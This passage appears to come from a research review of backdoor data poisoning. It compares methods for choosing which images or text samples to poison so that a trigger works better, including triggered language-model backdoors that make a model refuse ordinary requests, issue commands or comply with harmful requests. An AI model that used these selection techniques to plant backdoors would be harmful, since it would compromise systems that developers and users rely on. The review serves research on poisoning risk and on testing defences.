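Their search used 60 passes through the image data in total, while their version of FUS used 300. In one CIFAR-10 comparison with a small patch as the trigger, random selection gave an ASR of 85.72% at the lowest poisoning rate. The distance score raised this to 93.98% when the scoring model and the victim model had the same training settings, and to between 91.13% and 95.32% when the settings differed. The distance score did about as well as forgetting events at higher poisoning rates and better at very low ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because forgetting events are counted in whole numbers, so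 many samples tie.

When the scoring model had trained for more than about 15 passes, the samples chosen by distance did worse than random ones. Wu and colleagues explain that by then the model has already fitted the most influential samples, so their distances have shrunk. Forgetting counts need a longer run, because a sample can be forgotten at most once every two passes and early counts are too close together to distinguish samples well.

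Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, object that FUS ignores everything outside its pool. They instead give every training image xᵢ a mask value mᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker poisons the image and 0 otherwise. The attacker alternates between changing the mask to make the following loss as large as possible and training a surrogate to make it small:

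Σ [ (1 − mᵢ) L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + mᵢ L(f(τ(xᵢ); θ), t) ]

The idea is that if a model manages to learn the backdoor from hard samples, it will respond to easy ones too. The mask sounds like a choice of the whole set, but each update reduces to a pointwise score. For a given surrogate, the attacker takes the images with the largest values of

L(f(τ(x); θ), t) − L(f(x; θ), y)

A high score means the surrogate recognises the clean image easily but doesn't yet give the triggered version the target label. For example, suppose two frog images both have a loss of 2.0 with the trigger added. A clear one with a clean loss of 0.1 scores 1.9, while a blurred one with a clean loss of 1.5 scores 0.5. The attacker takes the same share of images from each non-target class and none from the target class.

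Zhu and colleagues compared this method with random choice and FUS on CIFAR-10. The victim model was a larger network than the surrogate.

| Trigger and poisoned images | Random | FUS | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 27 | 0.86% | 0.75% | 0.77% |
| Patch, 108 | 62.57% | 64.67% | 76.41% |
| Patch, 432 | 89.21% | 90.05% | 91.62% |
| Blended image, 108 | 50.65% | 51.13% | 64.60% |
| Blended image, 432 | 89.47% | 92.11% | 97.53% |

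No method could make the patch work with 27 images, but that threshold isn't general. In *Diversity Matters*, a patch on 20 randomly chosen images often worked. The mask helped most at intermediate budgets, where the attack could work but wasn't nearly perfect.

With 108 images, FUS was barely better than random choice. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues changed it so that the poisoned samples replaced the original images, whereas Xia and colleagues had added them to the complete dataset.

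Much of the mask's advantage also comes from the rules about classes. In a separate test with the patch, the full method reached an ASR of 80.58%. The ASR fell to 75.33% when the attacker could also pick images from the target class, and to 71.47% when the shares of the other classes could vary too. FUS reached 68.01%. The class rules therefore account for about nine of the 12.6 points between the full method and FUS, and the score accounts for the rest. With the blended image, the class rules account for a little over half of the gap.

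The images that the mask selected also had few forgetting events, although they made the attack work better than FUS's choices did. This conflicts with the idea that forgettable samples are the useful ones. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues counted the events while training on each finished poison set. If the model learns the trigger well from a set, it is less likely to forget any of the samples in it, so a low count could be a result of good selection.

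### How much the trigger changes a sample

All these methods choose samples by trying the attack on a surrogate, whose training may differ from the victim's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such differences in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*. They varied the victim's architecture, its optimiser and the random crops, rotations or colour changes that it applied to training images. In most cases, the samples that FUS had chosen did worse than samples chosen with a surrogate that matched the victim. Xia and colleagues had described the same samples as transferring well, which is also fair because they usually still beat random ones.

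Li, Sun and colleagues' own score requires no trial attack:

s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(τ(x)))

where φ(x) is the list of features that a pretrained network computes for the image. The cosine is close to 1 when the clean and triggered versions have nearly the same features. If two such similar pictures have different labels, the model has to learn the small difference between them, which is the trigger.

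On CIFAR-10, the 500 images with the highest similarity scores produced a better attack than the 500 with the lowest, but a worse one than 500 random images. Choosing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images worked better than all three. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the top 500's weaker performance to a lack of variety, and acknowledge that their score only filters out poor samples and doesn't identify the best.

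Li, Xia and colleagues saw the same pattern with a score based on curvature, which measures how much the trigger changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

γ(x) = ‖∇L(τ(x)) − ∇L(x)‖

The samples that FUS selects tend to have low γ. Yet the 500 images with the lowest γ did worse than randomly chosen images, while 500 drawn at random from the lowest 5,000 did better.

They used this to speed up FUS. In their version, FUS++, the attacker trains one model to calculate γ, discards the images with high values, and runs FUS on the rest. The clear benefit is a shorter search, which takes two rounds instead of 15. Over 16 victim configurations on CIFAR-10, FUS++ and FUS both had a mean ASR of 92.3%, although the paper presents FUS++ as more effective. FUS++ did somewhat better when the attacker had access to half of the training data (92.1% against 90.7%) and slightly worse with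 access to a quarter.

The gains from FUS++ varied greatly between kinds of data. It beat random choice by about one percentage point on news articles and three on environmental sounds, where the ASR rose from 77.0% to 80.1% at the lower of two poisoning rates. A model that estimates age from photographs has no target label, so the attacker wanted it to output a particular age. FUS++ reduced the typical gap between the model's output and that age from 3.66 to 2.03 years.

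Selecting samples with the similarity score is much faster than with FUS. On CIFAR-10, Li, Sun and colleagues measured 9,150 seconds for FUS and 562 for their method, including training the feature network, or 17 with the network already trained. The same network can be reused for other triggers, whereas FUS must be rerun for each one.

Across 72 combinations of trigger, victim architecture and image transformation on CIFAR-10, the similarity score always beat random choice and beat FUS 63 times. FUS tended to win when its surrogate had the victim's architecture and the trigger was the blended image. With fully matched settings, FUS reached an ASR of 91.1%, compared with 88.3% for similarity. In the main tests, Li, Sun and colleagues trained the feature network on the clean version of the victim's dataset, which requires considerable access. A feature network trained on ImageNet also beat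 random choice.

### Estimating the effect on the backdoor

Each of these scores measures something that may correlate with a sample's usefulness. In *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2025) try to estimate usefulness directly. They use influence functions, a statistical technique for predicting how a trained model would change if one training example were weighted slightly more.

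Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on the triggered training sample i, and g_v the average gradient over triggered images that the attacker has set aside. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. If sample i receives a small extra weight δ, the loss on the set-aside images falls by approximately

δ · g_vᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

This value is large when training on the sample moves the parameters in a direction that also helps the model give other triggered images the target label. The formula describes a small change to a fully trained model, so it is only a rough guide when an attacker adds hundreds of poisoned samples at once.

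Calculating the influence of every image would take a lot of computation, so Wei and colleagues average the features of each class and consider only the images closest to that average. They then take an equal number from every class, because they found that FUS chose very unequal numbers when the trigger was faint. On ten ImageNet classes with 1% of the data poisoned, the ASRs of FUS and of Wu and colleagues' distance score fell by more than 40% when the patch was half as strong.

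When the trigger was a faintly blended image, the overall attack success rate (ASR) was 49.5% for FUS and 57.5% for the influence method. The gap was wider in several classes, where FUS succeeded on no more than 30% of the triggered images. The influence method succeeded on more than half in every class.

Another test examined the parts of the method separately, using a somewhat stronger blended image on the ImageNet classes and on Raf-db, a dataset of facial expressions.

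| Selection by influence | ASR, ImageNet classes | ASR, Raf-db |
|---|---|---|
| From all images | 64.49% | 79.94% |
| From all images, equal numbers per class | 67.34% | 81.89% |
| From images near the class average | 68.94% | 83.20% |
| Near the class average, equal numbers per class | 70.94% | 84.94% |

Searching only images near the class average was meant to save time, but it also raised the attack success rate. If influence accurately predicted how useful a set of samples would be, searching fewer images could not produce a better set. Closeness to the class average therefore captures something about a sample's usefulness that the influence estimate misses.

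### How the scores compare

The table shows what each score favours and requires. The results come from different triggers, datasets and budgets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The last row uses FUS as its baseline instead of random choice.

| Score | Favours samples that | Requires | ASR, baseline | ASR, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | The model learns and then loses | Many full training runs | 87.1% | 92.3% |
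| Distance from target output | Are far from the target early in training | Many short training runs | 85.7% | 94.0% |
| Learned mask | Are easy when clean but resist the target label | A surrogate trained along with the mask | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| Similarity | Change little when triggered | A pretrained network | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Influence | Should most reduce the loss on other triggered images | A surrogate, set-aside images and approximate second derivatives | 49.5% | 57.5% |

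The papers agree that choosing by score usually beats choosing at random, but disagree on which score is best. Each reports that its own method does best overall. Wu and colleagues found that distance from the target output equalled or beat forgetting events, while Li, Sun and colleagues found that forgetting events beat distance for all four triggers they tested on Tiny-ImageNet. With the blended image, for example, they report 91.3% for distance, 92.9% for forgetting events and 94.8% for similarity. Wu and colleagues also found that a few extra passes of training can ruin the distance score, which could explain a poor result.

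### Atypical samples with correct labels

Turner and colleagues strengthened their clean-label attack by making the poisoned images harder to recognise. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen and colleagues instead looked for images that were already hard to recognise.

They reason that a strange-looking bird, perhaps half hidden or photographed from an unusual angle, also makes the model rely on the trigger, though less than a mislabelled frog does.

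They first tested this with a model trained on all the classes. They scored each bird picture's difficulty as the distance between the model's output and the correct label. This is Wu and colleagues' formula, applied to a clean picture and its real label. They then poisoned 10% of the target class with Barni and colleagues' sinusoid, choosing pictures harder than 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the class. The ASR increased with difficulty.

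An attacker who supplies only one class can't train such a model. In the method of Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker instead runs the target-class images through a public pretrained network, scores each image by how far its features lie from those of its nearest neighbours, and poisons the images with the highest scores. This requires no training, no knowledge of the trigger or victim model, and no images from other classes. In another version, the attacker trains a surrogate on the target class and unrelated outside images, then poisons the target-class images that are hard for the surrogate to classify.

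The nearest-neighbour score is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In one CIFAR-10 class, its correlation with the score from the fully informed model was 0.504, so each explains only about a quarter of the variation in the other. An image can be unusual for its class and still easy to tell apart from every other class, as a picture of a bird on a plain pink background might be.

Selecting samples improved several existing attacks on CIFAR-10, but the gains were weak on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. This is possibly because all pictures of one kind of sign show the same design, so even the most unusual picture contains most of the features that identify the class.

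The differences were largest in a test with Narcissus, the trigger that Zeng and colleagues compute to resemble the target class. The ASR was 13.06% with easy samples, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with hard ones. Zeng and colleagues choose their samples at random, so their trigger's apparent strength depends partly on which images happen to carry it.

Nguyen and colleagues favour images far from the rest of their class, while Wei and colleagues favour images near the class average. Whether the attacker can change labels explains at least part of this difference, because a typical frog is easy to learn as "frog" but hard to learn as "bird". A selection rule that works with false labels may therefore weaken an attack that keeps the correct ones.

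### Is it the sample or the pairing?

Li, Xia and colleagues conclude that a sample's usefulness comes from its interaction with the trigger, so an attacker cannot count on scoring a dataset once and using the result with any trigger. They ran FUS with one blended picture as the trigger, then poisoned the selected images with another. Images chosen with a cartoon picture also worked well with other triggers, but images chosen with a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not. The researchers suspect that the results transfer better between similar triggers.

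Image content alone could make the same picture a good carrier for one trigger and a poor one for another. For example, a trigger that brightens pixels hardly changes a white background but shows clearly on a dark one. The scores of Wu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Li, Sun and colleagues can reflect such differences because the attacker calculates the scores from triggered images.

Nguyen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score uses only clean images, so it doesn't depend on the trigger, yet it helped with both the sinusoidal and Narcissus triggers. Some of a sample's usefulness must therefore come from the image itself. This makes sense for clean-label attacks in particular, where the image's own features compete with the trigger.

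A sample's original class explains little of the benefit of FUS. The method tends to choose images from classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", for example, 18.8% of its choices were automobiles. Li, Xia and colleagues drew random images in the same class proportions and found almost no improvement over ordinary random choice. With "airplane" as the target, the ASR was 83.1% for ordinary random choice, 83.6% with the matched proportions and 91.0% for FUS. FUS's advantage therefore did not come from its class proportions, which may even have held it back. This is consistent with the finding that equal numbers per class can help.

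A sample's score can also depend on the other samples in the poison set. In the trials by Xia and colleagues, the model forgot a smaller share of the samples when more of them carried the trigger, so a picture that looked valuable in a small set could look worthless in a large one.

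## Choosing the poison set as a whole

The samples with the highest individual scores often don't form the best poison set. Two strong samples can be so similar that the second adds little, and two weaker ones can work far better together than expected from their separate scores.

### Single effects and pair effects

Let R(S) be the value of a poison set S, such as the attack success rate (ASR) of a model trained on it. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed and colleagues break this value into parts:

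R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

The constant c is the value with no poison. The first sum covers every sample i in the set, and aᵢ is the effect of that sample alone. The second sum covers every pair, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having both samples. A pair is redundant if bᵢⱼ is negative and complementary if it is positive. The dots stand for the effects of three or more samples together. A pointwise score estimates only aᵢ.

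Suppose an attacker can poison two of three samples, A, B and C. Poisoning each one alone would raise the ASR by 30, 28 and 15 percentage points, respectively. A and B are redundant, with a pair effect of −25, while A and C are complementary, with a pair effect of +20. B and C don't affect each other.

| Set | Sum of single effects | Pair effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 58 | −25 | 33 |
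| A and C | 45 | +20 | 65 |
| B and C | 43 | 0 | 43 |

The two best individuals, A and B, form the worst pair. The scores in this example are exact, so measuring them more accurately would not help. Muhamed and colleagues prove that a set of the best individuals can fall short of the best set by any amount if the pair effects are large enough. In practice, ASR can't exceed 100%, which limits the gap.

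They also measured the gap in a language model that they fine-tuned to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. The four samples that worked best individually gave an ASR of 49% when used together. When they built the set one sample at a time, always adding whichever helped most, four samples gave 76%. Four copies of the best single sample gave 0%.

The set built up step by step had an ASR of 0% with two samples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The stronger evidence that the samples interact is that the four best individual samples reached only 49% together. If the effects were independent and simply added up, those four would have formed the best set of four. The jump from 0% to 76% is weaker evidence, because independent effects could also produce it by adding up until they passed some threshold.

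Influence functions, the basis of Wei and colleagues' score, have the same limitation. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that they predict a group's effect on test loss by adding up the effects of its members. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows how this can fail even in linear regression, where the task is to find the data points whose removal would change a prediction most. If two points lie close together and far from the rest, removing one may barely move the fitted line because the other keeps it in place, but removing both can move it a long way. In other cases the effects cancel, and removing two points changes the prediction less than removing one.

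*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) notes that searching for the most influential set is usually infeasible because there are so many subsets. It gives a fast, exact solution for certain regression estimates, where a set's effect is a ratio of two sums. Training a deep network has no such simple form. Even measuring the effect of every pair would be impractical, since the 45,000 candidate images in CIFAR-10 form about a billion pairs. Attackers therefore need a faster way to estimate how samples combine.

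### An early sign in the curvature scores

A 2023 experiment by Li, Xia and colleagues gave an early sign of the problem. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by curvature, which is low when the trigger barely changes the gradient of the loss. Poisoning the 500 images with the lowest curvature worked worse than poisoning 500 chosen at random, and poisoning the 500 with the highest curvature worked worst of all. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 with the lowest curvature worked better than both random choice and FUS, their search based on forgetting events.

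They attribute the poor result of the lowest 500 to a loss of diversity. This is plausible, because earlier work they cite found low-curvature images to be centred, uncluttered and typical of their class, so the most extreme ones may look much alike. As they enlarged the low-curvature pool, the ASR rose at first, then fell as the pool approached the whole dataset. A larger pool presumably adds variety at first and later lets in too many poor samples.

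But the experiment didn't measure diversity directly. The images with the lowest curvature might also be poor samples individually, perhaps because the trigger hardly shows on them, and a random draw from a larger pool would contain fewer of them. Li, Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with their similarity score, but that score also favours images that the trigger changes little, so their result has the same two possible explanations.

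### Covering the candidate pool

Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection (DFCS), which Yang and colleagues introduced in *Diversity Matters* in August 2026, makes variety part of the selection rule. It is for dirty-label attacks with very few poisoned images. A public pretrained network turns each candidate image i into a list of features hᵢ, scaled to length 1. The method measures a set S by its coverage error, the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest chosen image:

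Δ(S) = (1/n) Σ min ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖²

The sum covers all n candidates, and the minimum is over the chosen images s. Finding the set with the lowest error again means searching all subsets, so DFCS uses k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into a given number of clusters. It makes one cluster for each image in the poison budget and takes the real image nearest to each cluster's centre. Choosing real images instead of the centres at most doubles the average squared distance. The selection uses no surrogate model and doesn't depend on the trigger.

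For example, suppose each image has only one feature. A hundred images lie at 0, another hundred at 10, and one outlier at 25. The attacker can poison two of them.

| Chosen images | Coverage error | Largest distance to a chosen image |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 52.9 | 25 |
| One at 0, one at 10 | 1.1 | 15 |
| One at 10, one at 25 | 49.8 | 10 |

A pointwise score could easily produce the first row, because images with nearly the same features often have nearly the same score. DFCS produces the second. The third row has two very different images but leaves half the pool poorly represented, which shows that a varied set doesn't always cover the pool well.

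### The two-term bound

Yang and colleagues support the method with a bound on how well the chosen images stand in for the whole pool. Suppose training takes one small step after the attacker replaces a clean image i with its triggered, relabelled version. Let A(i) be the resulting change in how strongly the model prefers the target label for some triggered test image. The bound compares the average of A over the whole pool with its average over the chosen set:

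|pool average − set average| ≤ L√Δ(S) + M·Γ(S)

L limits how much A can differ between images with similar features, and M is the largest size of A among the chosen images. The first term is therefore small when every candidate has a chosen image nearby. The second depends on

Γ(S) = Σ |wₛ − 1/B|

where B is the budget and wₛ is the share of the pool that lies closest to the chosen image s. Each chosen image counts equally in training, even if one represents far more candidates than another. If two images represent 90% and 10% of the pool, Γ is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8. If they represent half each, it is 0. DFCS aims only at the first term, though its sets also did well on the second.

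The bound gives a reason to expect that a well-spread set will resemble the pool, but it doesn't explain why such a set should beat random choice on average. A random set's expected value of A equals the pool average, so in this analysis random choice matches the pool on average and only varies from draw to draw. The analysis also sums the effects of individual images, so it leaves out interactions between them. DFCS's higher average ASR must come from something outside the analysis, such as these interactions or a steep loss of success in unlucky draws.

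### Seven ways to choose 20 images

Yang and colleagues compared DFCS with random choice and five scoring methods on CIFAR-10, using 20 poisoned images and five runs per method. One of the scores below, high-frequency energy, measures how much fine detail an image contains.

| Selection method | ASR, patch | ASR, blended image | Selection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.22% | 87.30% | under 1 s |
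| High-frequency energy | 84.32% | 88.50% | 2 s |
| Similarity | 85.69% | 93.66% | 43 s |
| Forgetting events (FUS) | 86.07% | 88.40% | 3,542 s |
| Influence | 86.15% | 89.37% | 2,828 s |
| Distance from target output | 91.06% | 92.76% | 354 s |
| DFCS | 98.32% | 96.40% | 21 s |

DFCS also had the highest average ASR with both triggers on Tiny-ImageNet and on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 2.38 to 8.71 percentage points across the six tests. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model throughout. The same chosen images worked with both triggers, which suggests that at this budget an attacker can gain a lot without choosing samples for a specific trigger.

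Three control experiments with the patch help show where DFCS's gain comes from. In the first, the attacker chose images at random but took as many from each class as DFCS did, and the average ASR was about 11 points below DFCS's. In the second, the attacker kept DFCS's clusters but took a random image from each instead of the one nearest the centre, and the ASR was 7.4 points below DFCS's. In the third, the attacker clustered each class separately, and the ASR was within 1.4 points of DFCS's. Class proportions thus account for about 6 of the 17 points between random choice and DFCS, and choosing central images accounts for more than 7, so spreading the images across clusters explains only part of the gain.

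Class proportions made almost no difference when Li, Xia and colleagues tested them with 500 images. The much smaller budget here may explain the contrast. If the nine non-target classes are equally common, a random set of 20 images misses at least one of them about 64% of the time, while a random set of 500 almost never does.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the two quantities in their bound track the errors they are supposed to limit. Across eleven selection methods and controls, the rank correlation was 0.81 for coverage and 0.45 for the unequal shares. These correlations support the geometry of the argument, but both errors describe a small training step in a clean model, not the ASR after full training. The main budget sweep covers only 17 to 20 images, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends to larger poison sets.

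### Why outliers do badly here

In *Diversity Matters*, the clustering method k-center performed poorly even though it too spreads its choices widely. It minimises the largest distance from any candidate to a chosen image. With the patch and 20 images, its average ASR was only about 51%, some 30 points below random choice, and its results varied greatly between runs. Most of the other clustering methods reached 95% or more.

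In the one-feature example, k-center would choose the third row, because including the odd image at 25 reduces the largest distance to 10. Yang and colleagues explain k-center's experimental results the same way, saying it may use its limited choices on images from sparse regions, which few ordinary images resemble. The trigger later has to work on ordinary test images, and a poison set made up of odd images represents those poorly.

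Clean-label attacks show the opposite pattern. With 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing images unlike the rest of their class raised the ASR from 45.01% to 92.14% for a patch trigger and from 60.54% to 85.42% for a sinusoidal one. On traffic signs, the patch's ASR rose from 5.80% to at most 10.91%. Utomo and colleagues cite earlier malware researchers who likewise argued for poisoning harmless programs that resemble malware.

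One explanation is the rule on whether the attacker can change labels. A clean-label attacker needs images whose natural features are weak, but a dirty-label attacker doesn't, because even a typical frog image is hard to learn when it is labeled "bird". The dirty-label attacker can therefore use typical images and focus on representing all the classes on which the trigger must work.

This also reduces the apparent conflict with Zhu and colleagues, whose learned mask favours "hard" samples in dirty-label attacks. A typical frog image can be hard in their sense, because the model easily recognises the clean image but has difficulty learning the target label for it.

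The budget could matter as well. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, studied which examples a developer should pay to have labelled, a problem without any attacker. They found that typical examples are best when the budget is small and atypical ones when it is large. Their theory divides the data into an easy region, which contains a share p of it, and a hard region. If the developer labels m₁ examples from the first and m₂ from the second, the expected error is

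p·E(m₁) + (1 − p)·E(αm₂)

where E falls as the number of examples grows, and α expresses how much less an example teaches in the hard region. In their illustration, E(m) = e⁻ᵐ, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. Starting from a random sample of m examples, an extra easy example lowers the error by about 0.8e^(−0.8m), and an extra hard one by about 0.02e^(−0.02m). The easy example is worth more until m reaches about 4.7. By m = 10, the hard one is worth about 60 times as much, because the model has already learned the easy region.

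Their practical method, TypiClust, closely resembles DFCS. It groups the images into clusters and takes the most typical image from each. When TypiClust chose ten CIFAR-10 images for labelling, a model that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points more than with random choice.

*Diversity Matters* used 20 images on CIFAR-10, while Nguyen and colleagues used between 250 and 1,000, so the two studies differ in budget as well as in labels. The switching point in the theory depends on the task, and the theory doesn't establish whether 20 poisoned images is a small number for learning a trigger. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test typical and atypical images under both label rules at the same budgets. The label rule seems the stronger explanation because it follows from how the two attacks work, whereas the budget explanation rests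 on an analogy with ordinary learning.

### Learning which sets work

Coverage is a fixed rule for what makes a good poison set. Muhamed and colleagues instead learned what makes a good set from measured results, in work on language models published in September 2026. Across three backdoors in a model with 8 billion parameters, they found success rates from 3% to 80% for poison sets of the same size.

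The SAILS method starts by fine-tuning the model on several hundred random poison sets and measuring how well each attack works. The attacker uses these results to train a scorer, a small text model that predicts a set's effect from its full contents. The scorer then ranks many untested sets, and the attacker fine-tunes the model on only a few of the most promising. The results are added to the scorer's training data, and the process repeats. The attacker finally keeps the set that worked best when tested, even if another set has a higher predicted score.

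Each method in the table used 1,500 fine-tuning runs. The pointwise method, the strongest one tested, estimates each sample's influence from the model's gradients and internal features.

| Method | Refusing ordinary requests | Issuing a command | Complying with harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, average | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of the random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
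| Best set by pointwise score | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best set by learned scorer | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

With an equal number of runs, the improvement over the strongest influence methods is 21 points. This is a fairer figure than the average improvement of 30 points in the paper's abstract, for which the influence methods had only ten runs each. The pointwise score, averaged over the three backdoors, did no better than testing 1,500 random sets and keeping the best.

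It is less clear how much of the learned scorer's advantage comes from modelling interactions, because the pointwise scores were also poor estimates of each sample's individual effect. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.52 for the first backdoor, 0.23 for the second and −0.17 for the third, where samples with higher scores tended to have slightly smaller effects. In the study's comparison of scorers, a linear model based mainly on the samples' average features ranked sets about as well as more flexible models. Much of the advantage may therefore come from learning from real fine-tuning results, with interactions adding to it.

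The best sets covered a wide range of topics, and penalising similarity between samples improved the pointwise method for two of the backdoors in larger fine-tuning runs. With this penalty, the method's best result for refusals was 76%, close to the learned scorer's 80%, but its best for commands was 49%, compared with the scorer's 69%. Selecting for variety alone did worse than using the pointwise score alone in the refusal test. As in the curvature experiment, diversity helps an attacker who can also filter out poor samples.

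### When a higher score means a weaker attack

Searching more candidates for high pointwise scores can weaken an attack. Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidates for a smaller language model from 900 to 50,000. The pointwise method found sets with higher scores, but their ASR fell from 36% to 16%. With the learned scorer, which they kept correcting with new test results, the ASR rose from 60% to 68%.

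They also tried rewriting poisoned samples to raise the pointwise score directly. The score roughly doubled for all three backdoors. The attack success rate rose from 38% to 69% for one backdoor but stayed between 9% and 13% for the other two.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once somebody optimises for it. Every score has errors, so searching more candidates finds more samples with mistakenly high scores. Learned scorers have the same problem. In the study, a text generator trained to maximise a fixed version of the scorer kept raising the predicted value, but the measured ASR levelled off.

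### The shortlist-regret bound

Testing a shortlist limits the damage from such errors, and Muhamed and colleagues prove by how much. Let R(S) be a set's true value and R̂(S) its predicted value. The attacker tests the sets with the highest predictions and keeps the best. The regret is the difference in true value between the best set that the scorer ranked and the set that the attacker keeps. It is at most

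[R(best) − R̂(best)]₊ + min [R̂(S) − R(S)]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the minimum is over the sets on the shortlist. The first term is how far the scorer underestimated the best set. The second is its smallest overestimate among the sets that the attacker tested.

Suppose the best set has a true ASR of 80% but a predicted one of 65%, so it misses a shortlist of three:

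| Set on the shortlist | Predicted ASR | True ASR | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Second | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| Third | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

The scorer underestimated the best set by 15 points, and its smallest overestimate was 2, so the regret can't exceed 17 points. The attacker keeps the third set, and the actual regret is 12 points. Without testing, the attacker would have chosen the first set, and the regret would have been 40 points.

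If the best set is on the shortlist, the regret is zero. If it isn't, every shortlisted set has a predicted value at least as high as the best set's, so its true value can be lower only if the scorer underestimated the best set, overestimated the shortlisted one, or both. This holds for every set on the shortlist, so the attacker can use the one with the smallest overestimate. If no prediction is wrong by more than η, the regret is at most 2η.

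The bound applies to any scorer, including a pointwise one, so it supports testing but doesn't favor set-level scoring over other kinds. It also compares the result only with the sets that the scorer ranked, and an unranked set may be better. Finally, it assumes that each test gives a set's exact value, but real training varies from run to run.

### Using a set on another model

An attacker often can't fine-tune the victim's own model, so Muhamed and colleagues tested sets chosen for one model on nine others. They compared the best of ten selected sets with the best of ten random ones, using the model's loss on the target output rather than the ASR. The selected sets did better on six of the nine models for refusals, four for commands and six for harmful compliance. That is 16 of 27 comparisons, not many more than the 13 or 14 expected by chance, and several of the differences were tiny.

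The scorer itself transferred better between small and large fine-tuning runs of the same model. After learning from small runs, it chose sets with an average ASR of 69% in larger ones. Random choice with about the same total computing time reached 52%. The whole approach also worked on other tasks:

- For a model that writes computer commands, the ASR was 67%, compared with 47% for the best random set.
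- For a shopping agent, the figures were 91% and 84%.
- For a model with a trillion parameters, which the researchers could fine-tune only through an online service, they were 72% and 46%.

All of this assumes the attacker can repeat the victim's fine-tuning many times on the same or similar clean data. The study estimates the computing cost at roughly $75 to $150, so access is a greater obstacle than money. Its main experiments processed all the training data in every step, which makes results reproducible but is unusual in practice. With ordinary small batches, the selected sets still did better on average than those from the influence methods, but results varied between runs. When the researchers doubled the clean data without adding poison, the ASR dropped to 0% with full-batch training but reached 71% in some small-batch runs.

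### What random tests miss

Developers and researchers usually test a defence or a training process against randomly chosen poison. In the refusal experiment, 82% of random sets had an ASR of 0%, so a developer who tested five of them would find no successful attack about 37% of the time. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%, while another set of the same size succeeded on 72% of triggered prompts. Random choice also did worse in the image experiment, where 20 randomly chosen images gave an ASR of 81.22% with the patch and DFCS gave 98.32% without any trial attacks.

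Random tests understated the risk by a large margin when the attacker could repeat the victim's training, but the gap was small or uncertain when the attacker had to choose the set on a different model. Muhamed and colleagues showed that undefended models are more vulnerable than random tests suggest, but they didn't test their sets against specialised defences, so their results don't show whether existing defences would fail.

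Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, make a related criticism of research on targeted poisoning. Studies usually average results over randomly chosen target inputs, which hides large differences in how easy each input is to attack. They want researchers to test an attack on the hardest inputs before calling it effective. Averaging over random choices can make an attack look stronger than it is against a difficult target and weaker than it is with a well-chosen poison set.

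## What attack success rate and clean accuracy measure

Most published results on backdoor attacks come down to two fractions. The attack success rate is

ASR = (eligible triggered test inputs that receive the target output) / (all eligible triggered test inputs)

and clean accuracy is

clean accuracy = (test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly) / (all test inputs without a trigger)

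The formulas are simple, but researchers differ on which inputs to count, how to train the victim model and how many times to train it. As a result, the same attack can score close to 100% in one paper and close to zero in another.

### Which inputs count

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them in the target class. Suppose an attack fails completely, so the model ignores the trigger and classifies every image correctly. If the researcher adds the trigger to all 10,000 images, the model still gives the target label to the 1,000 images in that class, so the ASR is 10%. If the researcher leaves the target class out, the ASR is 0 out of 9,000, or 0%.

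The difference between the two methods shrinks as attacks get stronger. If the model assigns the target label to 8,100 of the 9,000 other images and to all 1,000 target-class images, the two methods give 91% and 90%. The difference is greater when the target class is large. The first class of the celebrity-face dataset CelebA-8 has 28% of the training images, which probably explains why Lin and colleagues found an attack success rate of about 28% for a celebrity-face model without a backdoor.

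In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues leave out the target class, calculate the attack success rate for each remaining class and average the results. On CIFAR-10, this gives the same result as pooling all the remaining images, because the classes are equal in size. The two methods may give different results when class sizes differ. If a trigger works on 95% of 900 images from one class and 15% of 100 images from another, pooling gives 87% and averaging the classes gives 55%.

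For language models, researchers also have to decide which outputs count as a success. Muhamed and colleagues count a response as a success if it contains the attacker's target text. In their shopping-agent experiment, the attacker wants the agent to buy a particular product, but they count any session in which the product's brand name appears, so an agent that searched for the product and then bought something else would count.

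### Comparing with an unpoisoned model

An unpoisoned model sometimes gives the target label to triggered inputs too, so an attack success rate should be compared with this baseline. For the checkerboard trigger, the baseline was 5.20% on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1% on the other three datasets. Several rival attacks scored below 1% in the same comparison, but they used other triggers, so the checkerboard's 5.20% baseline doesn't show that they did worse than no attack.

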